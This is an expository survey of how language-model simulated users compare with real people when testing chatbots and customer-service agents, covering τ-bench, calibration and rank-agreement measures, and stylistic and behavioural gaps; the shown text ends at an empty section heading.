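# Simulated Users and Human Studies in Testing AI Systems Before Release

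## What a simulated user is and what it would have to replace

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to an AI system, so that the system's developer can test it without recruiting people. Developers of chatbots, recommender systems and agents (systems that act through software tools, for instance by changing an order) use simulated users widely, mainly because testing with people is slow and expensive. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and nine language models, and put the cost of simulated users at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation. Whether a test with simulated users gives the same answer as a test with people depends on what the developer wants to find out.

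In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the same customer-service tasks with both people and models as the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier that works poorly, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The recruited person typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, and tried again with a username. When the agent later asked which order it was, the person replied "I am not sure". OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the same customer to the same agent, wrote in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one polite message. Its conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the person.

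A developer first wants to know from either run whether the purifier gets returned. Usually they also want to know how the agent recovers from a failed login, whether the customer would use it again, and whether this version does better than last month's. The failed login never came up in the simulated run, so the developer can't learn from that run how the agent recovers. One pair of conversations is weak evidence, and Zhou and colleagues chose this one as an illustration. In practice a developer runs many tasks and computes a success rate, the share that the system completes correctly. The developer needs to know the success rate with customers, and the simulated rate is an estimate of it.

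### How the simulation runs

The test's author first writes an instruction describing who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. In one instruction from Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used customer-service benchmark, the model plays a woman who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

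This instruction goes into the simulated user's prompt and is hidden from the assistant being tested, an arrangement Dou and colleagues call information asymmetry. If the assistant had the instruction, it could do the whole job without asking anything, and the test would no longer involve a conversation. The simulated user does not see the assistant's database lookups.

The simulated user then writes an opening message. The system replies, perhaps after several tool calls, and the test program adds the reply to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the simulated user, which writes the next message. Dou and colleagues treat each message as a random draw from the model, with odds that depend on the simulated user's information about the person and the goal, the person's writing style and the conversation so far. Because the draw is random, the same instruction produces a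 different conversation each time, and the developer can repeat a task to see how consistent the system is.

A simulation needs a rule for ending the conversation. In Yao and colleagues' design, the simulated user emits a stop signal, and the program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, add a maximum number of turns. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommenders, includes a simulator with a separate "stopping prompt", which decides before each message whether to continue. The stopping rule affects the score. If the simulated user leaves before stating every requirement, the system fails on requirements it was never given. A simulated user that never leaves gives the system more chances to correct its mistakes than a customer would.

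### Prompted, profile-based and fine-tuned simulators

The simplest simulated user is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a customer. It needs no data from real people. Its weakness is that developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and cooperative, and the model keeps these habits when it plays the customer.

A profile-based simulator also gets a description of a particular person. Dou and colleagues' profiles for maths tutoring list the concepts a problem requires and the student's grasp of each, on a four-level scale from knowing it well to never having encountered it. They also describe how the person writes, including a range for message length. The researchers had GPT-4o extract these profiles from the person's conversation with a chatbot. A profile of this quality therefore requires an earlier human study, which limits what the developer saves when testing with a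 new population.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 384,336 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Each conversation provides one training example for every user message and one for the decision to stop. The models also learn to follow a short summary of what the user wanted, which the researchers kept vague because a model given all the details tends to recite them.

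Gul and colleagues find that prompted assistants stay on task but sound unnatural, while most fine-tuned simulators sound natural but drift off task. They trained their own model, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for covering the task and for getting a classifier to mistake it for a real user. They call a simulated conversation valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task's requirements, ends with an explicit stop, avoids crude errors such as copying out the instruction, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. That is a large improvement, but UserLM-2.0 still fails this fairly lenient test on more than half of the tasks.

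Programs that simulate users are much older than language models. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web*, trace them in search research to 1973. In dialogue research, *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) cites statistical models of users from 1997 and, from 2007, agenda-based simulators, which use handwritten rules to work through a list of goals. These rules are easy to inspect, but a domain expert has to write them. Neural simulators learned from data instead, but needed a lot of it. Prompting a language model requires neither handwritten rules nor a large training set, which explains its popularity. However, Balog and Zhai's book *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) raises a new concern that the model may simulate a "superuser" because it has more knowledge than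 most people.

Zhou and colleagues separate two jobs that any type of simulated user can do. The simulated user produces the user's messages, and it may rate the system afterwards. A developer can also give the rating to a different model, as Dou and colleagues do, or to a fixed rule such as the database check. A model can be passable at one job and poor at the other, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

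### The human studies it would stand in for

In a role-play study, recruited people pursue a goal that the researchers assign to them. This is the nearest human equivalent of a simulation, because the person and the model start from the same instructions. Zhou and colleagues showed 451 participants the same kind of instruction that the models received, let them chat until they typed a stop command, and then asked whether the task had succeeded, how smooth the interaction was and whether they would use the agent again. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, told their participants not to make up information and otherwise to talk as they normally would. The drawback of role-play is that participants don't actually have the problem they are assigned, such as a faulty air purifier. Dou and colleagues made the task somewhat less artificial by letting people choose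 their own maths problem or writing topic and think about it before the chat began.

A randomized trial assigns people at random to different systems, or to either a system or whatever they would have used without it. It can measure what happens to them afterward, such as whether a student passes a test a week later or a patient goes to the right clinic. A transcript of a conversation with a real or simulated user does not contain these outcomes.

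Developers with a product already in use have records of users' conversations, searches and purchases. These users had real goals, but nobody wrote them down, so researchers have to infer them or do without. In *Sim4IA-Bench*, Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) withheld the last query from real sessions on an academic search engine and had simulators propose ten candidates for it. Records are also of limited use for testing a new version, because everything users typed was a response to the old one. If the new version asks a different question, the records don't include users' answers to it.

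An A/B test avoids the problem by giving randomly chosen customers one of two versions and comparing what they do. It captures decisions that people make with their own money and time, and the number of decisions is often very large. But it exposes customers to the untested version, so it is a poor first check on anything that could do harm.

Balog and Zhai compare these methods by what each controls. User studies capture real interactions most faithfully in a controlled setting, but they are expensive and nobody can repeat them exactly. Online tests measure actual usefulness at scale but don't control who takes part. Simulation is repeatable, so Balog and Zhai place it in the middle of the process, where it narrows down the candidate systems before real people test those that remain. This role is more modest than replacing human studies, and it requires a different kind of accuracy.

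### What it can mean to agree

Simulated and real users may agree in communication style (the length, tone and completeness of their messages), in the ratings they give the system, or in how often the system succeeds with them. Agreement on one of these measures does not guarantee agreement on the others. On Zhou and colleagues' 100-point scale for similarity of communication style, the model Qwen3-235B scored 60.8 and GPT-4o only 31.5, yet GPT-4o reproduced the success rates seen with people at least as well. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares whole distributions of behaviour, whereas, according to the paper, researchers typically check single responses or features. Checking single responses can miss that a simulator leaves out impatient customers altogether, because each message it does write could still have come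 from a person.

For choosing between systems, agreement on their order may be enough. Take three systems with these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| System | With simulated users | With people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 45% |
| B | 72% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 65% |

Simulation overstates every rate by 15 to 20 points but ranks the systems correctly. A developer who only wants the best of the three would correctly pick C, but one who releases nothing below 70% would approve both B and C, even though neither reaches 70% with people.

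The order survives here because the simulated users make life easier for all three systems by about the same amount. Suppose instead that simulated users always make clear requests, that half of people's requests are vague, and that system C copes badly with vague ones:

| System | Clear requests (all simulated users) | Vague requests | People (half clear, half vague) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 55% | 60% |
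| B | 72% | 58% | 65% |
| C | 80% | 30% | 55% |

Now C is the best system in simulation and the worst with people. The simulated results are the same as in the first table, so a developer who has only simulated results cannot tell which case applies. The average gap between simulated and real rates is actually smaller in the second case, about 12 points compared with 17 in the first.

Two further kinds of agreement concern differences between groups of people and the decisions people make. If a system serves speakers of one dialect worse than speakers of another, a single simulated success rate cannot match both groups, and an average over everyone may hide the difference. Seshadri and colleagues recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for this reason. Decisions matter to a shop, for example, because it cares whether customers buy or leave. A simulated shopper may sound exactly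 like a customer and still buy things no customer would, which is a failure of decision fidelity.

### Two measures

Calibration error measures agreement on success rates. Seshadri and colleagues adapted it from a test of whether a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One sorts the tasks into groups of similar difficulty, takes the gap between the two success rates in each group, and averages the gaps:

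$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b \left| s_b^{\text{human}} - s_b^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_b$ is the system's success rate on group $b$ with each kind of user, and $w_b$ is that group's share of the tasks. Grouping the tasks keeps opposite errors from cancelling. For example, a system might succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones with simulated users, and on 75% and 35% with people. If the two groups are the same size, both averages are 55%, but the calibration error is 15 points.

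The result depends on how one forms the groups. Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty by the system's success in five simulated runs, so the simulated success rate in their hardest group is zero by construction, and the rate with real people cannot be lower. Part of the gap between simulated and real users in the hardest and easiest groups therefore comes from the method. Zhou and colleagues used the average over all their simulators, which weakens this effect. Their separate batches of human participants differed from one another by 0.081, or about 8 points, on the same measure. This difference is the human ceiling. Zero is not a realistic target because a simulated user cannot reasonably be expected to predict people better than other people do.

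Rank correlation measures agreement on order. The usual version, Spearman's, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d_i$ the difference between system $i$'s two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). It is 1 for the first table above and -0.5 for the second. With three systems it can take only four values, so a high figure from a handful of systems means little. One can also compute it over single conversations, which is much more demanding, since two people who use the same assistant on the same topic often rate it differently. Dou and colleagues report it for single conversations, for whole systems and for groupings in between, and a correlation at one level says little about another. Kendall's τ is a similar measure that counts the pairs on which two orderings agree, subtracts those on which they disagree, and divides by the number of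 pairs.

### Resembling users and predicting performance

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that how a simulated user should match real users depends on what it is used for. When developers use simulated users to train a system by trial and error, the simulated users should behave as real users do in each situation. When they use them for evaluation, the system's measured performance with simulated users, $M(CA, U^*)$, should be within some tolerance ε of its performance with real ones, $M(CA, U)$. Bernard and Balog do not think it is enough for a simulator to rank systems correctly. In their example, two systems score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.80, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the systems correctly, but only the second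 would be much use to someone deciding whether the systems are good enough.

The simulator that behaves most like people does not always predict best. Bernard and Balog tested this with five sets of dialogues, on subjects from bus timetables to shopping. For each set, they ranked four simulators by two measures of behavioural similarity and by how closely each matched the true success rate. Kendall's τ between the similarity and prediction rankings was negative in six of the ten comparisons. In one case, a simulator that was more lifelike than another on both measures missed the true success rate by 0.80, while the other missed it by 0.20.

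The experiment is small and rather artificial. The simulators were simple probability models with settings for patience and attitude. Four of the five datasets had no record of which dialogues succeeded, so the researchers assigned success by a formula whose weights they admit are somewhat arbitrary. The experiment shows that a simulator can meet one of the two aims without meeting the other, but not how often this happens with language models.

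Later evidence with real people supports the training half of the argument. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. People preferred the copy trained against a fine-tuned simulator to the original in 58% of comparisons. They preferred the copy trained against a prompted simulator in 51%, which is no detectable improvement. Yet when this second copy was tested with the same prompted simulator, language models scored it 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. The human study used different judges and tasks, so the simulated user may not explain the whole discrepancy. Still, a developer who relied on the simulated score would have reported a 20-point gain that people did not notice,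 at least on the writing tasks.

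## Whether simulated users write and behave like people

One way to check a simulated user is to compare its conversations with real ones and count the differences. Researchers don't need to know how well the AI system did in either set, so they can use old chatbot logs and compare thousands of conversations.

### Length, politeness and friction

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with simulated users. 146 people held 2,124 conversations with an assistant about planning a trip, planning meals, buying a gift or learning a skill. OpenAI's GPT models, each playing a user with a profile, held another 1,856 conversations on the same subjects. GPT-4o labelled most of the behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own on a sample at least 89% of the time for every feature.

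| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per message | 37 | 178 |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Conversations with no feedback | 72% | 0.3% |
| Promises to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Polite tone | 5% | 99.8% |

Labelling errors can't explain gaps of this size. The assistants also differed, since people got one of several companies' models at random and simulated users always got a GPT model. But this explains little, because people gave no feedback in 76.5% of their conversations with GPT models and 68.6% of those with other models, both far above 0.3%.

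Wang and colleagues also found some similarities between simulated and human users. Both groups usually asked for a broad plan and then refined parts of it. GPT-4o rated the advice highly useful in over 98% of each group's conversations, though a rate that close to the maximum is weak evidence that the users themselves were alike.

The participants flagged more false statements by the assistant than outside annotators found in the simulated conversations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people asking for specific things, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course, which the assistant then made up. The comparison is weak because different people judged the two sets of conversations. If the explanation is right, tests with simulated users that never ask for links can't show that the assistant invents them.

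Wang and colleagues assigned tasks to their participants, but Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, started from 1,000 logged conversations in which people pursued their own goals, in 16 domains from cybersecurity to poetry. A model summarised each person's task, and seven simulated users then attempted it. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, errors, personal details and knowledge. They made some of the measurements with word counts and a grammar checker, and others with a GPT-5 model. They had first checked the model's labels for intent, feedback and personal details against their own labels for 90 conversations.

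Real users typed about 150 words per conversation, while the six prompted simulators averaged from 309 to 2,102. The simulators also gave more praise, volunteered more context and mostly made fewer grammatical errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users spare the assistant many of the difficulties that real users create, such as missing context and mistakes.

A more detailed user profile made one of these problems worse. When the researchers replaced "a human user" with a profile suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, the personal details the simulated users disclosed became less like those real users disclosed, for all three models tested. Perhaps the models work whatever is in the profile into the conversation, whereas a person asking about diet may never mention a diagnosis.

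The simulators also made different requests from real users. For job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve a résumé. A developer relying on GPT-4o-mini would mostly test the chatbot's career advice and learn little about how well it writes résumés.

The seventh simulator was UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' turns. It came closest to real users on five of the seven measures for which Liu and colleagues report a distance. But some of the 1,000 conversations come from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs on which it was trained. UserLM-8b's conversations were also too short, at 90 words, partly because Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and rejected any message longer than 25 words.

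Simulated users' writing style is easier to fix than their behaviour. *TRACER* (2026), on customer service, lists the reasons for judging simulated users non-human. For Gemini and Doubao models, a lack of human imperfection, such as typos and unfinished sentences, was cited 94% to 99% of the time. The paper's own trained simulator largely removed this problem. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes simulated players of the board game Othello who could consult an AI assistant. Adding 14 real messages to the prompt raised their stylistic similarity to real players from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. But the simulated players still named exact board squares more often than real players did, and kept a message to a single purpose less often. The researchers replayed real participants' messages instead for their main causal test.

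Simulated users also differ from real users in when they convey each part of a task. Gul and colleagues found that real users convey 56% of the task in their first message, while assistants prompted to act as users convey much more. In most fine-tuned simulators, 18.6% to 50.5% of turns are "empty", compared with 6.9% of real users' turns, which fits these simulators' tendency to drift off task.

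### Plausible messages and missing people

All these comparisons use averages or one feature at a time, which can hide the absence of whole groups of users. Suppose that a shop's customers behave in four ways (the numbers are invented):

| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Explains everything in one polite message | 30% | 90% |
| Types a few words and waits | 40% | 10% |
| Gives a wrong detail and corrects it later | 20% | 0% |
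| Disputes the answer | 10% | 0% |

Every simulated conversation here is plausible by itself, so the simulator's errors are visible only when you compare the two columns. Thirty percent of customers behave in ways the simulator never produces, and the largest group makes up 40% of real customers but only 10% of simulated ones.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, by Mehri, Laban and colleagues, compares real and simulated users without choosing in advance which behaviours to look at. The researchers took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model then described how each user made requests, responded to answers, gave background and phrased things, and what each message did (inform, reject, thank and so on). The descriptions leave out the topic. When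 the researchers compared the raw conversations instead, the shared subject matter alone made every simulator look close to real users.

The next step turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions lie close together. A clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups, which take the place of the four rows above. If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in group $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the main measure of the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

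$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M(c) = \frac{P(c)+Q(c)}{2}$$

It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. It rises when the simulator fails to produce behaviour that people show or produces behaviour that they don't.

To find the human ceiling, the researchers paired each real conversation with another person's conversation about a similar goal. The divergence between the two human groups was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. The best for writing was UserLM-8b, which scored 0.411 but again had the advantage of having trained on WildChat. The best prompted model for writing scored 0.466.

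The clusters also show that, on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. But it missed terse, businesslike users who give orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely show.

Using several models as simulated users has limited benefit because many of them behave alike. In 30% of the pairwise comparisons between simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the coding score only from 0.246 to 0.226.

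The method holds up fairly well. Fifteen annotators saw sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. Changing the number of clusters hardly changed the ranking of simulators. The size of the gap is less certain, because the real users talked to older ChatGPT models and the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they use. The human ceiling doesn't correct for this, since both groups of people used the older models.

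### Why a better assistant need not be a better simulated user

A simulated user should mostly do the opposite of an assistant, which should answer questions, accept suggestions and keep helping for as long as the user wants. Naous and colleagues tested whether models do this. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. In another test, the assistant proposes a different topic, and GPT-4o kept to its original goal 71% of the time. UserLM-8b scored about 94% on both.

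The smaller and weaker GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o on both tests, scoring 80% and 89%, and was also better at ending conversations. GPT-4o did better on the other three of the six measures, which concern variety, rewording the goal and sounding natural. These results therefore don't establish the claim in Naous and colleagues' summary that better assistants make worse simulated users. On coding, Mehri and colleagues found the opposite pattern in more recent models. GPT-5.4 was closer to real users than its two smaller versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer than the lighter Gemini models. But Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did worse than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, so a model's skill as an assistant is a poor guide to how well it simulates users.

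Training a model to be an assistant probably explains some of the gap between simulated and real users. Naous and colleagues got better simulators when they started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to be an assistant, than when they started from a finished assistant. Mehri and colleagues compared a small Qwen model before and after assistant training, and the version without it wrote more like real users (0.557 against 0.609, where lower is closer). That comparison covers only one pair of models on one task, so it is only weak evidence.

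### Who judges the likeness

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether a simulated user seems human. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took 795 real conversations from four public datasets and had six models rewrite the user's side. It gave the assistant the original conversation so that both versions followed the same course. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, saw a real and a rewritten conversation without labels and chose the one whose user sounded more human. On the two datasets built around clarifying questions, it preferred the users played by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by Claude Sonnet 4 itself to the real people, so it must have been rewarding something other than resemblance to people.

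Scores also depend on the judge. Different judges gave the same GPT-4o simulated users scores from about 0.45 to 0.81 for similarity to the real user, and GPT-4o gave the highest. Hathidara and colleagues also had people score some of the conversations. The rank correlation between Claude's judgments and theirs was 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity and 0.53 to 0.67 for choosing between real and simulated users. This agreement is decent but too weak to separate two simulators of similar quality.

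A simulated user can also sound human without behaving like the person it simulates. In one real conversation, the user said that Mark is faster than Mary and Mary is faster than Joe, then asked whether Joe is faster than Mark. GPT-4o, simulating this user from only a short topic phrase, instead asked whether Usain Bolt or a cheetah is faster. On one dataset, replacing the full description of the user's goal with such a phrase raised Claude Sonnet 4's win rate against real users from 0.62 to 0.84 but slightly reduced its similarity to them.

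*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) reports that simulated users scored higher than the users in a set of human-written dialogues, even on realism. GPT-4o-mini scored the user's side of tool-using conversations on seven qualities, including realism, clarity and progress towards the goal. Simulated users averaged 0.851 overall and 0.766 on realism, compared with 0.772 and 0.610 for the users in the human-written dialogues. Gholami and colleagues attribute the gap largely to length and protocol. The simulated conversations had more follow-up questions, which raise the score, and the assistants and tools differed. The human-written dialogues came from a benchmark and often read like one, so they are a weak stand-in for real users.

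A more basic problem is that the scoring scheme rewards clear, relevant messages that move the task along. Comparisons with real users suggest that simulated users already have too much of these qualities. The scheme also doesn't penalize vagueness because, as Gholami and colleagues point out, a user who never commits to anything specific can't get it wrong. Two simulators in the same study scored 0.858 and 0.862 overall, though the first mentioned half as many specific names or items per message as the second.

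More specific questions seem to work better. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 Mini rated messages on brevity, informality and the pace at which they give information. Over 998 pairs, real messages averaged 4.07 and model-written versions averaged 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63% of the pairs and lower in 12%. But these criteria come from known differences between people and models, so a simulator could learn to satisfy them and still differ from people in ways nobody has listed.

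### Whether the differences change a test result

Liu and colleagues warn that easy-going simulated users could make a system look better than it is. That is a reasonable guess, but their comparison can't confirm it, and Mehri and colleagues say they did not measure the effect on evaluation. Some differences in style may be harmless, since a customer needs the same refund whether or not they say thank you. Leaving out the order number is more likely to matter, though a good agent will ask for it.

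Naous and colleagues had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, which scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The choice of simulated user can therefore change a result by 17 points. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, and UserLM-8b does write more like a person. But it also added demands that were not in the task far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%) and conveyed somewhat less of the required information, which may have caused some of the failures. Finding out how GPT-4o would score with real users requires people to attempt the same tasks with it. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison in customer service, and Dou and colleagues did so in tutoring and writing. Both groups also measured how closely simulated messages resemble real ones.

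## Customer-service tests repeated with real people

In 2026, two groups of researchers replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with real people. Seshadri and colleagues compared several groups of people on a few tasks, while Zhou and colleagues compared people to 31 simulated customers on every task.

### How τ-bench works

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. The shop's database holds 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent reads and changes these records with tools, which are small programs that each do one thing, such as look up an order or cancel a reservation.

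The agent also gets a list of company rules. The shop, for example, allows only one exchange per delivered order, so an agent that exchanges a keyboard without asking whether the customer wants to exchange anything else can't exchange the thermostat later. The tools enforce some rules by returning an error, but the agent has to apply others itself, such as how many free bags each kind of passenger gets.

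The automatic check compares the final database with the correct one and also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for. In the task with the water bottle, the pet bed and the office chair, the agent passes only if it returns the bottle, refunds the right card, changes nothing else and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64, the savings from the two options.

This check is fast and objective, but it only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. To meet this condition, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for each task, ran it with one model as the customer and another as the agent, and reworded it until they saw no ambiguity. They note that an agent can still pass while breaking a rule, for example by issuing a refund the customer hasn't confirmed.

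The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was under 25%. A few attempts are therefore a poor guide to how hard a task is.

### Success rates with people and with models

Zhou and colleagues recruited their 451 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They collected three human conversations for each of the 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent passed 63.6% of the time with human customers. It passed more often with most general-purpose models as the customer. The highest pass rate with any of these models was 77.8%, so a developer using that model would have overestimated the agent's pass rate by 14 percentage points.

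However, the agent's success rate was below 63.6% with each of the four models that researchers had trained specially to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models' poor instruction-following rather than to greater realism. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Seshadri and colleagues measured how much the choice of simulated customer matters by itself. They kept GPT-4o as the agent, ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four models as the customer, and got these average success rates:

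| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The standard deviation between runs with the same customer was between 1.2 and 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 9-point range. The range is even wider for newer models. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) paired a GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulated customers on 375 tasks from a later version of τ-bench, which adds telecoms and banking. Average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In the shop tasks alone, success was 58.8% with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer and 88.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per customer, but chance can't explain a 30-point difference over 114 tasks.

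No people took part in the experiment, so it can't show which simulated customer behaves most like a real one. But it shows that a developer comparing two versions of an agent has to test both with the same simulated customer. Otherwise, changing the customer could easily affect the results more than changing the agent.

Jain and Sandhu also help explain why a simulated customer can behave unlike a person and still give a reasonable success rate. They had a language model check whether each simulated customer followed its instructions. The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average, and in many cases raised it. Simulated customers abandoned or changed their goal much less often, but when they did, the success rate fell by about 52 points.

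In successful conversations where the customer volunteered information, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. A developer would still see the right success rate, but would learn less about whether the agent can get information from a customer who doesn't offer it.

### Likeness and calibration

Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulated customer with an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores. Four scores concern behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they deal with uncertainty and ask questions, and how they react to errors. Each of these averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. If the count is $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the score for that count is

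$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The sixth is 100 × (1 − calibration error).

These are the results for people (one batch of participants compared with another) and for five of the 31 models:

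| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
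| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0 compared with 92.7 for people. The human score of 97.4 for ratings is suspiciously high, since one would expect two people who had separate conversations with the agent to disagree more than that. But even if that score were 75, about the same as the models', the human index would still be 89.

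The index is of little use to a developer who mainly wants an accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest index of the 31 models but the lowest calibration error, equal to the human figure. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a slightly higher index and by far the worst calibration error. Calibration counts for only a sixth of the index, and most of the rest depends on how customers write.

Most or all of the human calibration error of 0.081 could be noise, because each batch of participants had only one conversation per task. If the five difficulty groups had 33 tasks each, two batches of people with identical true success rates would still typically differ by about 8 percentage points in a group by chance. By this rough calculation, a simulated customer with an error near 0.081 is about as accurate as a study of this size can detect. The median model's error was 0.123, so many of the models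 were not far from that limit.

### Trying to fix the customer with a better prompt

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers less polite and forthcoming by giving GPT-5-mini a new prompt on 50 tasks. The prompt told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
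| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that change strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, as instructed, but it became too uncertain and changed strategy even less often than before. The index fell by more than 6 points, much of it because the score for reactions to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. This score depends on rare events, such as emotional words in about 1% of messages, so with 50 tasks a handful of messages can change it a lot. The increase in calibration error is more worrying, although it is also based on only 50 tasks.

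*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a more systematic attempt. A program repeatedly rewrote the instructions about the customer's manner and kept the versions whose conversations were most like the human ones from Zhou and colleagues' study. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer, the average of the four behaviour scores rose from 57.1 to 74.5. People scored 93.4. In a blind test on shop conversations, annotators judged these simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated customer.

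So prompting can make simulated customers look much more human. The researchers didn't test whether it also makes the agent's measured success rate more accurate, and there is reason to doubt that it does. One set of instructions that the program produced tells some customers to withhold at least half of what the agent asks for. That may look realistic in a transcript, but it could easily make an agent fail more often than it would with real people.

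### How much of the second study's error comes from its method

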